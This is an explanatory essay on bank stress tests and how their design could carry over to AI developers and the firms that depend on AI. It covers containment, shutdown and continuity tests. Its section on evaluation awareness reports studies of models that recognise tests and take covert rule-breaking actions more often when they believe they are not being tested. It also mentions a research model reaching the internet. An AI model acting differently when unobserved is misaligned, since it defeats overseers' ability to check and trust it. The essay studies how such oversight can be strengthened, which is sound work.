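The Federal Reserve says the scenario is not a forecast. Under its rules, unemployment in the scenario normally rises to at least 10% however healthy the economy is, so if unemployment is 4%, the increase is at least six points. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, explains the reason in his speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Borrowers look safer than they are in good times, and a model that relied on how they looked then would badly underestimate how many would default in a slump.

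The Federal Reserve then applies its own models to detailed data from the banks. The invented bank with £6 of equity and £50 of risk-weighted assets shows how this works. It has lent £60 in mortgages and £20 to businesses. A simple loss model multiplies three numbers for each kind of loan:

*loss = amount lent × share of loans that default × share of each defaulted loan that the bank can't recover.*

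Suppose that in the scenario 8% of the mortgages default, and the bank loses a quarter of each because house prices have fallen. It loses £1.20. If 15% of the business loans default and the bank loses half of each, it loses another £1.50. A second model estimates what the bank earns from interest and fees after paying its running costs, here £1.30 over two years. Putting the two together gives the path of the bank's capital:

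| | Start | End of year 1 | End of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses during the year | | £2.00 | £0.70 |
| Income during the year | | £0.50 | £0.80 |
| Equity | £6.00 | £4.50 | £4.60 |
| CET1 ratio | 12% | 9% | 9.2% |

The bank passes, because its lowest ratio, 9%, is above the 4.5% minimum. But the test also sets its capital requirement. Since 2020 each American bank in the test has had a stress capital buffer in place of Basel III's fixed conservation buffer:

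*stress capital buffer = projected fall in the CET1 ratio + a year's planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%.*

The bank's ratio fell by 3 percentage points. If it plans to pay £0.20 of dividends in a year, that adds 0.4 points, so its buffer is 3.4%. With the 4.5% minimum, it needs a ratio of 7.9%, before any surcharge, to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. Until 2020 the Federal Reserve judged each bank's dividend plans directly, and could object because the projected capital was too low or because it thought the bank's planning was poor.

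In the 2026 stress test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected $708 billion of loan losses, including roughly $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on business loans and $75 billion on commercial property. Income offset much of this, and the banks' combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points. All 32 banks stayed above the minimum capital ratio.

The test still depends on regulators choosing a severe enough recession and on models that estimate its effects accurately. The floor limits the damage from errors in either, because even a mild scenario can't take a bank's buffer below the 2.5% that Basel III would require anyway.

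### The American test of 2009

By the autumn of 2008, investors no longer trusted the large American banks. The banks had complicated direct and indirect exposures to mortgages, and many couldn't credibly estimate their potential losses. Investors assumed the worst and drove down the banks' share prices, which made it harder for the banks to raise the capital that would have reassured investors.

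The Treasury and the Federal Reserve responded in early 2009 with the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, a test of the 19 banks and financial firms they considered most important to the financial system. The scenario was a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected. It included a further severe fall in house prices because investors feared housing losses most. The regulators estimated a range of loss rates for each type of loan and went back and forth with each bank about its exposures. Supervisors checked the banks' data and assumptions and compared estimates from several independent methods.

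Regulators announced in May that ten of the 19 firms were short of capital, by $75 billion in total. They gave the ten firms six months to fill the gap, and nine raised the money from private investors by the deadline. Bank share prices had fluctuated amid speculation about the results, but they recovered after the announcement. The price of insurance against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis, though lending took longer to recover.

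The regulators also published the scenario, the basic method and each bank's result, so investors could judge whether the test had been tough. Borio and colleagues describe a similar reaction in Europe, where markets welcomed the publication of how much each bank had lent to each government, which let investors run their own scenarios instead of having to trust the official one.

Publishing bad results in a panic is dangerous because a bank that regulators publicly identify as weak may face a run the same day. Investors know that regulators are aware of this, so they have reason to suspect that any test has been designed for everyone to pass. In 2009 regulators could risk failing a bank because public support was already in place. Congress had provided money through the Troubled Asset Relief Program, and the agency that insures American deposits was guaranteeing banks' other borrowing. A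 bank that failed the test and could not find investors could get capital from the government. This backstop presumably also made private investors more willing to buy shares, since the bank was less likely to collapse soon afterward.

Borio and colleagues consider such a backstop essential for any test run in a crisis, and warn that investors will assume a test without one was made weak on purpose to justify doing nothing. They also favour setting each bank's target as an amount of money to raise, because a bank cannot meet that target by lending less. A bank can meet a target for its capital ratio by cutting its lending, which is how prudent banks deepened the slump in 2008.

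It is hard to know how much the test contributed to the recovery, because the Federal Reserve was also supporting the economy in many other ways. Barr, who calls the test "remarkably successful", worked at the Treasury when it took place. But the timing of the market's reaction and the private money that followed suggest that the information from the test mattered. The regulators did not have to predict a crisis, because they were already in one and knew that housing was the problem.

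### Tests as early warnings

Borio and colleagues know of no stress test of a whole banking system that detected the growing danger before the global financial crisis. On 19 August 2008, in the same quarter that Iceland's crisis began, the IMF reported that the country's banks were above minimum regulatory requirements and that stress tests suggested the system was resilient.

To find out whether the tests had been unlucky or badly designed, Alfaro and Drehmann, in *Macro stress tests and crises*, an article from December 2009, went back to 43 banking crises in 30 countries since 1974. For each one they built the kind of simple test that an official could have run beforehand, in four steps:

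1. They estimated a model that predicts a country's economic growth from its own recent growth, using only data from before the crisis.
2. They found the model's worst mistake, the quarter in which growth fell furthest below its prediction, and used a shock of that size as the scenario.
3. They applied the shock to the model a year before the crisis began and recorded how far growth fell.
4. They compared this with how far growth actually fell during the crisis.

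If a country's worst earlier surprise cut growth by 4 points in the model, for example, and the crisis then cut it by 6, the test was too mild. Most were:

| Crises | Number | Share in which the test was milder than events |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Began before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| Began in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| Followed three years of growth above 2% a year | 29 | 83% |
| Followed three years of growth below 2% a year | 14 | 36% |

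The last two rows show that the test was severe enough in nearly two-thirds of cases when the economy was already weak, but usually not when it was strong, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

In 28 of the 43 cases, the models' statistical relationship between past and present growth also broke down around the time of the crisis, usually once it was under way. In a panic, depositors withdraw their money, banks ration loans and governments intervene on a huge scale, so data from calm years are a poor guide.

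Real stress tests use many more variables than this, and officials can choose harsher scenarios than the worst event in their data. Alfaro and Drehmann doubt that complexity helps, because a model with hundreds of equations has hundreds of relationships that could break down. Their study also measures only whether the scenario was severe enough. A regulator with a mild scenario could still protect banks by assuming heavy losses from it or by setting a high pass mark. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on history to choose scenarios, but weaker evidence against stress tests in general.

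Longer histories would include worse events. Alfaro and Drehmann cite work by Haldane showing that the 2008 crisis was not unusual for Britain compared with the record of share prices since 1693 or economic growth since 1857. But an official who used such histories would have to argue that an eighteenth-century crash is relevant to modern banks.

Regulators usually want scenarios to be "severe yet plausible", and in good times they tend to put plausibility first. Before August 2007, the gap between two short-term interest rates that reflects how much banks trust one another had stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 percentage points. During the crisis it rose above 3. In 2006, few people would have considered that figure plausible enough for a stress test.

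Borio and colleagues think mild scenarios are only part of the problem. They argue that most models leave out the forced sales and lending cuts that make a crisis worse, so the models show little damage unless the initial shock is enormous. Yet banking crises often start without an enormous shock. They tend to begin near the peak of a boom in credit and property prices, when the system is so fragile that an ordinary disappointment can bring it down. Fast growth and high profits also make banks look strongest at that point, so a test based on their latest financial accounts starts by overstating their strength.

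New financial products add to the difficulty because nobody has seen how they behave in a crisis. The three economists showed this by reconstructing a common test of asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of loans such as mortgages. The test assumed, as analysts often did before the crisis, that these securities would behave like company bonds with the same credit rating. It then applied the highest default rates ever recorded for such bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and a fall in price three times as bad as in the worst year since 1990. Actual losses were still worse than the test projected for every rating except the highest.

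The fault at the Swiss bank UBS was in its internal models. The bank had bought partial protection on a large holding of mortgage securities. Because historical data suggested this was enough, the models counted the risk of the whole position as zero. Even a stress test that used the actual events of 2008 as its scenario would have shown no loss on that position. UBS needed public money to survive.

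A regulator's test can also become outdated. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages, passed their supervisor's stress test before the government had to rescue them in September 2008. According to Barr, the test had become formulaic and missed the growing risks. A fixed model will miss such risks if the loans change, because it judges new, riskier mortgages by how older ones performed.

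Borio and colleagues conclude that such tests suit crisis management but are unreliable as early warnings. They suggest making scenarios harsher when other indicators, such as unusually fast growth in credit and property prices, signal trouble. That would help, but foresight would again depend on the credit gap and similar indicators, despite their faults.

The current American test avoids part of this criticism. It doesn't depend on detecting a boom, because the rules require a scenario with a deep recession every year. Its weakness is that the recessions are all much alike. In the 2026 scenario interest rates fall, which raises the value of the bonds that banks own, whereas Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rates had risen. Barr also points out that the test leaves out the contagion that would follow if several large banks were in trouble at once, a gap that tests of the whole financial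 system are meant to fill. Under Barr, who took charge of supervision in 2022, the Federal Reserve began running extra scenarios that didn't affect capital requirements. One combined recession with high inflation, and in another, large firms outside banking collapsed.

### Should banks know the questions in advance?

The stress capital buffer made the test more consequential, and banks began to object to how little they knew about it. Each year the Federal Reserve chose a new scenario and published a description of its models, but not the full detail. Hintze (2026) reports that the largest banks had long wanted this to change. In December 2024 their trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, complaining that its opaque models produced volatile results.

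Volatility is costly for a bank. Suppose the invented bank's projected fall in capital is 3 percentage points one year and 4 points the next, because the new scenario is harsher on mortgages. Its requirement rises by a point, and it needs another £0.50 of equity, though it has made no new loans. It will probably keep extra capital in case this happens again. Banks also argue that regulators should not impose a binding requirement without letting the public examine how they calculated it. A hidden model can be wrong in ways an outsider would notice. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, makes this argument for disclosing the models, saying that public comments would help correct their deficiencies.

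The main argument for secrecy is that banks will game a test they understand, and there is evidence that they already have. In the late 2010s, some bought what Barr calls "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. Suppose the invented bank buys one for a few pence and it pays £0.50 in the first year of the scenario. The bank's lowest ratio rises from 9% to about 10%, and its buffer falls from 3.4% to the 2.5% floor. For some real banks, the contracts reduced projected losses by billions of dollars.

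The contracts gave little real protection because they expired quickly, and a bank would have had to keep buying new ones as a real recession approached and their price rose sharply. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The episode gives both sides some support, since banks will exploit whatever they know about a test, but they did so while the models were still partly secret, and supervisors caught them.

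Barr set out his other objections when the Federal Reserve proposed to publish everything (Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). The most serious are these:

- Banks could move into whichever assets the models treat too kindly. If they all did so, the test itself would push them towards the same risk.
- Banks will complain about assumptions that raise their requirements and keep quiet about those that lower them, so each round of comments will tend to weaken the test.
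- Every important change to a model will need a public consultation, which will make it slow to respond to new products. This is how he thinks Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's test went wrong.
- If banks can predict their requirements, they will keep less capital above them.
- The Federal Reserve can't take back a model once it has published it.

These are mostly predictions. Barr also gave one measurement, of the effect of changing the models rather than publishing them. He said that if the Federal Reserve had used its revised models for credit, market and operational losses in 2024 or 2025, banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, equivalent to $115 billion. The Federal Reserve argued that changes to its income model would largely offset this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new income model relies on industry estimates, which banks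 would have an incentive to make more optimistic.

The two sides want different things from the test. Predictability does limited harm to a test meant to set a buffer, as long as the scenario is severe and supervisors watch for tricks like the macro hedges, but it defeats a test meant to discover weaknesses nobody knew about. Barr would separate the two purposes. He would fix the buffers by ordinary regulation, with higher ones for banks that trade heavily, and let the Federal Reserve test whatever scenarios it likes. Banks would then have little claim to see the models, because the results would no longer set their requirements. The drawback is that buffers would match each bank's risks less closely.

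### Where the American test stands in late 2026

The Federal Reserve chose to publish its stress test models and scenarios. On 24 October 2025 it issued two proposals, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) summarised. One invited comments on the models and on a permanent process for consulting the public about scenarios and important model changes. The other covered the 2026 scenarios.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve approved the year's scenarios but froze every bank's stress capital buffer until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of the comments. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), saying that the freeze left the buffers at outdated levels and was an example of the stagnation he had warned about. The June test therefore had no effect on capital requirements. *Banks ace stress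 test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that it also produced the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since the 2020 reform. The Federal Reserve described the scenario as similar in severity to the previous one, but Barr had said the proposed version was at the mild end of past tests.

The final rules came on 30 September. The Federal Reserve's board approved them by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report on the announcement, gives the main changes:

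| Part of the test | New rule |
|---|---|
| Scenarios and models | The Federal Reserve asks for public comment every year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models |
| Market shock for banks with large trading businesses | Each bank faces two shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss counts |
| Stress capital buffer | From 2028 the Federal Reserve averages a bank's results from the last two tests |

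With averaging, the harsher scenario would raise the invented bank's buffer by half a point instead of a full point. The Federal Reserve expects the changes together to roughly halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements without materially changing their total. It will wait until 2028 to start averaging so that both years' results come from models that have been through public comment. The second market shock is a sensible defence against gaming because a hedge against one shock may not protect against the other.

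Barr voted against the rules, arguing that they would significantly weaken the test. The banks were satisfied enough that on 3 December their trade groups told a federal court in Ohio they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). Nobody will know for some years whether banks have learned to game the published models, and the first clear evidence may come from a recession.

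### Reverse stress tests

An ordinary stress test estimates the damage a chosen scenario would do to a bank. A reverse stress test starts with the bank's failure and works out what could cause it, so nobody has to decide in advance which recession is plausible.

Suppose the invented bank fails when it loses its £6 of equity, and to keep the sums simple, suppose it earns nothing in the meantime. It could get there in several ways:

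| Cause | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Mortgage defaults, with a quarter of each loan lost | Defaults on £24 of the £60 of mortgages (40%) |
| Business defaults, with half of each loan lost | Defaults on £12 of the £20 of business loans (60%) |
| A run, with the bank selling its bonds at full value and then its mortgages at 80p in the pound | Withdrawals of £44 of the £94 it owes (47%) |
| Fraud, a court fine or a cyberattack | One loss of £6 |

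Each of these looks unlikely, but a more plausible combination could also make the bank fail. If the recession in the earlier test costs the bank £2.70 in bad loans, withdrawals of about £33, or 35% of what it owes, would be enough. Losses also make a run more likely, so the managers now know to worry most about a run during a recession, and they can ask how many depositors would leave and how fast. An ordinary test of loan losses would have passed the bank without considering withdrawals.

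Engineers often test things until they break. Writing in 2012, Borio and colleagues knew of no authority that had tested a financial system this way. They thought a regulator could begin with banks' own lists of "death threats", the events that managers believe could kill the firm. Other economists had proposed such reverse tests as a simple way to find weaknesses in countries with too little data to model losses in detail.

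A reverse stress test can also expose a bad model. If a model implies that a bank would survive unless 40% of its mortgage borrowers defaulted, but similar banks have failed after much smaller losses, the model is probably missing something, such as the risk of a run.

Somebody still has to judge which possible causes deserve attention, and that judgement can be as complacent as the choice of an ordinary scenario. Officials in 2006 might have worked out that a freeze in lending between banks would be fatal, then dismissed it because it had never happened. The method also finds only failures that the testers' model or imagination allows for. UBS could have searched its model for a fatal loss on its protected mortgage securities and found none, because the model valued the whole position at zero.

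## Stress tests for AI developers and for those who depend on AI

Bank stress tests check whether a firm or a whole system could survive a bad event. In AI, people use the phrase for three kinds of test, and the most common kind doesn't check survival.

| Test | What testers examine | What they want to know | Nearest equivalent in banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | An AI model | Whether it can do something dangerous, or behaves badly under pressure | Judging how risky a loan is |
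| Containment test | A developer's staff, controls and plans | Whether the developer could stop a misbehaving or stolen model and repair the damage | A stress test of one bank |
| Continuity test | Organisations that rely on AI, or that attackers could target with it | Whether essential services would keep running | A stress test of the whole system |

Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's records starts deleting them. A model evaluation might have caught the fault before the hospital bought the agent, if somebody had thought to look for it. A containment test measures how quickly the developer's staff notice, cut the agent off and warn other customers. A continuity test measures how many patients the hospital can treat while its records are missing. Containment and continuity tests can assume that something has gone wrong, so the testers needn't know what would cause it.

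Most AI testing so far consists of model evaluations. The EU's Code of Practice, developers' safety frameworks and two of Mehta's three scores all depend on them. These evaluations are useful, just as estimates of loan risk are useful to a bank supervisor. But the supervisor also needs to test whether the bank could survive if those estimates were wrong.

Containment tests are rarer and tend to follow an incident. For example, OpenAI used AI agents to attack its own restricted environments in September 2026, but only after a research model had reached the internet.

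### What the bank tests teach

American regulators could run a tough test in 2009 because Congress had already provided $700 billion to support the banks. Without such support, regulators are reluctant to run a public test that might reveal bad news, because they may have no way to contain the fallout, as Kathryn Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper on bank stress tests that Microsoft published.

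An AI regulator would have the same problem. Suppose it tests five developers and finds that one would need three days to shut down its most capable model. If it publishes the result, attackers learn which developer to target. If it keeps the result secret, outsiders can't tell whether the test was rigorous. In 2009 the government could cover a bank's capital shortfall, but money can't quickly fix a developer's controls. So the regulator would need the power to suspend the model and some assurance that the model's customers could manage without it. Continuity tests could provide that assurance, so it makes sense to run them first.

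When a bank fails a stress test, its shareholders usually lose some dividends, a penalty that a regulator can impose without causing a crisis. If the only penalty for an AI developer were a ban on its model, regulators would probably avoid failing any developer.

Who runs the test also matters. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011, but governments had to rescue it that October. The European Central Bank led a tougher exercise in 2014, after examining the quality of banks' assets. Central banks have more staff and more protection from political pressure than most regulators. The comparison only suggests that these advantages helped, because by 2014 the worst of the crisis had passed and a harsh result was less dangerous.

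Credit rating agencies show the risk of leaving tests to private firms. Before 2008 they graded mortgage securities for safety, and the banks that created the securities paid for the grades. A few large banks created most of them, so an agency that was too strict could lose a lot of business. The agencies also advised banks on how to design securities to earn the grades they wanted. American rules barred some investors from buying securities without high ratings, so the agencies' mistakes spread widely.

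AI evaluators could face the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies, because a few developers decide which outside evaluators to hire and how much to show them. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill before the US Congress, would require the largest developers to hire federally certified evaluators for continuing safety reviews. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook and a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objects that this would recreate the conflict that discredited the rating agencies. Certification wouldn't remove the conflict, which persisted at the leading rating agencies even though the US government had officially recognised them since 1975. A regulator could instead assign an evaluator to each developer and recover the cost through a fee. The developer would still control access to its model unless the law also required it to cooperate.

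### Hughes's shutdown test

In a September 2026 column, Hughes proposed a containment test modelled on bank supervision, to accompany supervisors working inside each developer. He argues that AI systems would pose an enormous risk if they gained control of power grids, payment systems or transport. Each developer would therefore have to show, in scenarios it had not seen beforehand, that its staff could override or shut down a system that had gained such control.

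In such a test, supervisors might tell a developer that its model is sending harmful instructions to a regional power grid and that the account normally used to stop it no longer works. They would then measure how long staff take to find someone with the authority to act, cut off the model and confirm that it has stopped. The test would expose a missing phone number or an untested off switch as readily as a technical flaw.

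Hughes takes the idea of secrecy from the Federal Reserve, which he says hides its scenarios so that banks can't rehearse. That precedent is weaker now that the Fed has opened its scenarios to public comment, but banks argued for disclosure because the Fed's tests affect their capital requirements, which a shutdown test wouldn't.

Secrecy also matters less in a stress test than in a model evaluation, where practising on the questions may improve only the score. Staff who practise shutting systems down get better at it, much as a school gets better at evacuating by holding fire drills. They may learn only one routine, though, so supervisors need to vary the scenarios.

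The proposal's main gap is that it tests only the developer. If a model ran a power grid, shutting it down could cause a blackout. The grid's engineers would have to take over by hand, so they need to take part in the test. Some customers also run models on their own computers, where the developer may be unable to shut them down. Somebody must list the systems that matter. A reverse stress test could help by starting from a model that nobody can stop and working out how that might happen.

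### Emergency exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imagined emergency as the organisers reveal new events. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, a four-hour session with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. A second exercise that September simulated an incident affecting financial services. CISA used both to write the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, which sets out how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents.

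In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, players act as governments and companies making decisions over several years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and their colleagues, draws on 43 games. It reports that races between the teams were destabilising, that international agreements often emerged but proved fragile, and that cybersecurity was crucial. These are the organisers' observations of a game they ran themselves, so they are weak evidence of what real governments would do, but better evidence of which decisions players find hard.

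Tabletop exercises are cheap and good at showing who would need to call whom, but participants can say they would restore a system within a day without having to do it. An exercise becomes a stress test when it has a measured result, a pass mark and a consequence for failing.

### The Bank of England's AI scenarios

Britain's financial regulators have moved furthest towards a continuity test. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a report by MPs, found that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers, ran no stress tests specific to AI. The committee told them to start. It had heard that more than 75% of British financial firms use AI, according to QA Financial, a trade publication. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told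 the inquiry that such tests could be valuable.

The MPs accused the regulators of waiting to see what happened. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, rejected this in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and said that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with other countries to simulate AI agents trading in financial markets, to find out when they would all buy or sell together. Each agent might look sensible when tested alone, so a regulator can only discover this herding by testing many at once. Breeden's evidence suggested that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, but she warned that the risk could grow rapidly.

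In July the Financial Policy Committee went further and used three scenarios for how advanced AI might change cyberattacks. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, explained in a letter to the MPs that the threat depends on three things:

- how quickly firms find and fix flaws in their software
- whether new abilities help attackers more than defenders
- how soon criminals get access to the most capable models.

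The danger varied between the scenarios, but in all of them AI could greatly increase the number of software flaws that firms have to deal with. This could cause trouble even without an attacker, because firms and suppliers make mistakes when they rush out fixes, and a bad fix can take down a system that many others use. The finding is useful because a firm can prepare to handle many fixes at once without knowing which scenario will happen. However, it is a judgement, and the letter gives no estimate of losses or probabilities.

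Bailey expected future tests to put more weight on disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through shared suppliers. The Bank was also considering a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service while a firm's own systems were down.

The breach of Hugging Face that month strengthened the Bank's case. Its policy committee said in September that incidents during AI tests reinforced its calls for firms to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* for November 2026 added that AI agents were proving hard to control, individually and in groups, and that shared technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together.

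Several exercises were under way or planned by late 2026. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describes the test of private markets, and Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes the others:

| Exercise | Date | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| System-wide test of private markets | Due to finish in 2027 | AI companies lose value and AI development stalls during a deep recession |
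| Industry simulation of a failure at a global cloud computing provider | October 2026 | None reported, though AI services often run on such providers |
| Exercise for financial authorities | December 2026 | Several incidents involving advanced AI happen at once |
| Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test | 2027 | Advanced AI disrupts financial firms, which must respond and restore services |

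The operational stress test comes closest to what the MPs asked for, although it will take place at least a year after they asked. Firms seem to accept the need, since 88% of respondents to a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected advanced AI's hacking abilities to affect their risks moderately or greatly within two years. Turmoil caused by AI was also an option for the next system-wide test, but the Bank had not decided, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal.

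The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* quotes Bailey as saying that regulation is "not, in my view, the right place to start", and that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" must come first. This order makes sense for rules about AI models, because a regulator that can't measure a danger will struggle to write a rule about it. It makes less sense for the power to act on a test's results, because regulators needed that power in 2009 before they dared to run a tough test.

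### A worked test: two weeks without a leading model

Most of the Bank's scenarios concern attackers who use AI or investors who lose faith in it. Firms could also come to depend on a model and then lose access to it. A supervisor could test for this danger using the same four elements as a bank stress test. The figures below are invented.

In the scenario, a developer discovers a serious fault in its leading model on a Monday morning and withdraws the model from every customer for 14 days. The supervisor doesn't need to specify the fault. Two weeks is severe but plausible, since OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, though that pause affected training and internal use, not customers.

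To measure exposures, the supervisor asks each bank which essential services use the model, how much work its staff and older software could do without it, and how long customers could safely wait. One bank gives these answers:

| Service | New cases a day | Cases a day without the model | Longest acceptable wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking suspicious payments | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1 day |
| Assessing loan applications | 2,000 | 800 | 30 days |
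| Fixing software flaws | 30 | 10 | 10 days |

The calculation is simple. Each day the bank adds the cases it couldn't handle to a backlog, and

*wait = backlog ÷ cases the bank can handle in a day.*

Without the model, the backlog of payments grows by 1,000 a day and reaches 14,000 after two weeks. The bank can check 9,000 a day, so a customer whose payment is held at that point waits about 1.6 days, longer than the limit allows.

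The bank replies that it will switch to a rival developer's model on the third day, which would stop the backlog at 2,000 payments. The bank would pass if assessed alone. But the supervisor has collected plans from ten banks of the same size, and all ten name the same rival, which has spare computing for only a quarter of their work. From the third day, each bank recovers a quarter of the checking capacity it lost and can check 9,250 payments a day. Its backlog grows by 1,000 a day for the first two days and by 750 a day for the other 12, reaching 11,000.

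| Service | Limit | Wait after two weeks with no substitute | Wait under the bank's own plan | Wait if all ten banks switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking suspicious payments | 1 day | 1.6 days | 0.2 days | 1.2 days |
| Assessing loan applications | 30 days | 21 days | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| Fixing software flaws | 10 days | 28 days | 1.3 days | 14.7 days |

To pass, the bank must keep every service within its limit when all ten banks switch, so it fails on payments and software fixes. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would have passed all of them. Bank regulators made the same error, the fallacy of composition, before 2008.

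The consequence of failing should be serious enough that banks try to avoid it, but mild enough that supervisors are willing to impose it. The supervisor could require the bank to close the gap within six months, and forbid it to hand any more essential work to AI until it has. The bank could pass by training staff to check another 150 payments and fix another four flaws a day, or by paying the rival to reserve computing for it. Like the limits on dividends, the ban would restrict the bank's expansion without interrupting services that customers already use.

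The developer needs a separate test of whether it can withdraw the model. The supervisor could measure how long the developer takes to disable every copy, including those inside other companies' products, and how many essential customers receive a warning. A developer can't withdraw a model it has released for anyone to download, so its customers' continuity plans would have to allow for a dangerous model remaining in use elsewhere.

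Stress tests for AI can borrow some of their design from banking. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends that supervisors and banks build separate models and run them at the same time, testing the largest banks every year and the next tier every other year. Separate estimates would help here because each bank has a reason to exaggerate what its staff can do without AI. Staff who haven't checked payments by hand for two years may also be slower than the bank thinks. The best check is to turn the AI model off for a real day and count the payments staff check, although that costs money and some customers would wait longer.

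The supervisor still has to guess the length of the outage. A reverse stress test would avoid that by finding the day on which the bank first breaks a limit. If all ten banks switch to the rival, software fixes break their limit on day 10 and payments break theirs on day 12. The supervisor can then judge whether a little over a week is long enough. It would be wise to publish only the combined results, because criminals could exploit knowing which bank is slowest to check suspicious payments.

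### Models that recognise a test

Mehta's robustness score, like any model evaluation, would be unreliable if models behaved differently during tests. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model may recognise a test from an implausible company name or a convenient opportunity to cheat.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 1,000 records of AI models at work and asked models to judge which came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored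 0.92. Both did better on tasks in which the AI acted as an agent, which is worrying because a model can do the most damage in those tasks. However, the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted.

In a second 2025 study, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in its o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Further experiments showed that covert actions became rarer when a model believed it was in a test and more common when it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at spotting tests, but the researchers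 couldn't determine how much.

By 2026 the problem was interfering with safety assessments. In February, Anthropic published Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, a document describing its safety tests. The card reports that Apollo Research saw no egregious misbehaviour in early tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its real behaviour without substantial further work.

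Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use, but models are also getting better at noticing small inconsistencies. Testers can also try to suppress the internal activity that corresponds to a model recognising a test. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased somewhat, which suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look better behaved than it was. Monitoring models in real use avoids this problem but finds faults only once a model is already in use. Hughes's secret scenarios don't solve the problem of models recognising tests, because a model can recognise a scenario as artificial even if nobody at the company has seen it.

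Containment tests are easier to protect from a model that fakes good behaviour. To find out whether staff could stop a hostile model, supervisors can have a skilled person or an attack program play the model, as OpenAI did with its teams of agents, and tell it to resist as hard as it can. The test then works even if the real model would behave well during it, provided the stand-in is at least as resourceful as the model. The model can't fake its behaviour in the two-week continuity test because it is switched off.

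## Linked failures, wind-down plans and emergency lending

A bank can fail because its losses exceed its capital buffers, or because depositors leave while those buffers are still full. To limit the damage, regulators require extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most harm, make banks keep assets they can sell quickly, and arrange for a failing bank's investors to pay for its rescue. Governments also insure small deposits, and central banks lend during panics. The market panic of March 2020 and the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse in 2023 tested these arrangements, and each time the authorities did more than they had planned.

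### Which banks pay a surcharge

Basel III's systemic surcharge applies to about thirty banks. Regulators score each large bank on five equally weighted measures: size, links to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. The score on each measure is the bank's share of the total for all the banks in the sample. If a bank has 2% of the total size, 3% of the links, 4% of the hard-to-replace services, 2% of the complexity and 4% of the cross-border business, its overall score is the average, 3%. The surcharge starts at a score of 1.3%, and a bank scoring 3% faces a surcharge of 1.5% of risk-weighted assets.

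The surcharge is meant to equalise the expected harm from each bank:

*chance of failure × damage if it fails = the same for every bank.*

A bank whose failure would do four times as much damage as an ordinary bank's should be a quarter as likely to fail. If each extra percentage point of capital halved the chance of failure, the bank would need two extra points. Regulators use banks' past losses to estimate how much extra capital actually reduces that chance.

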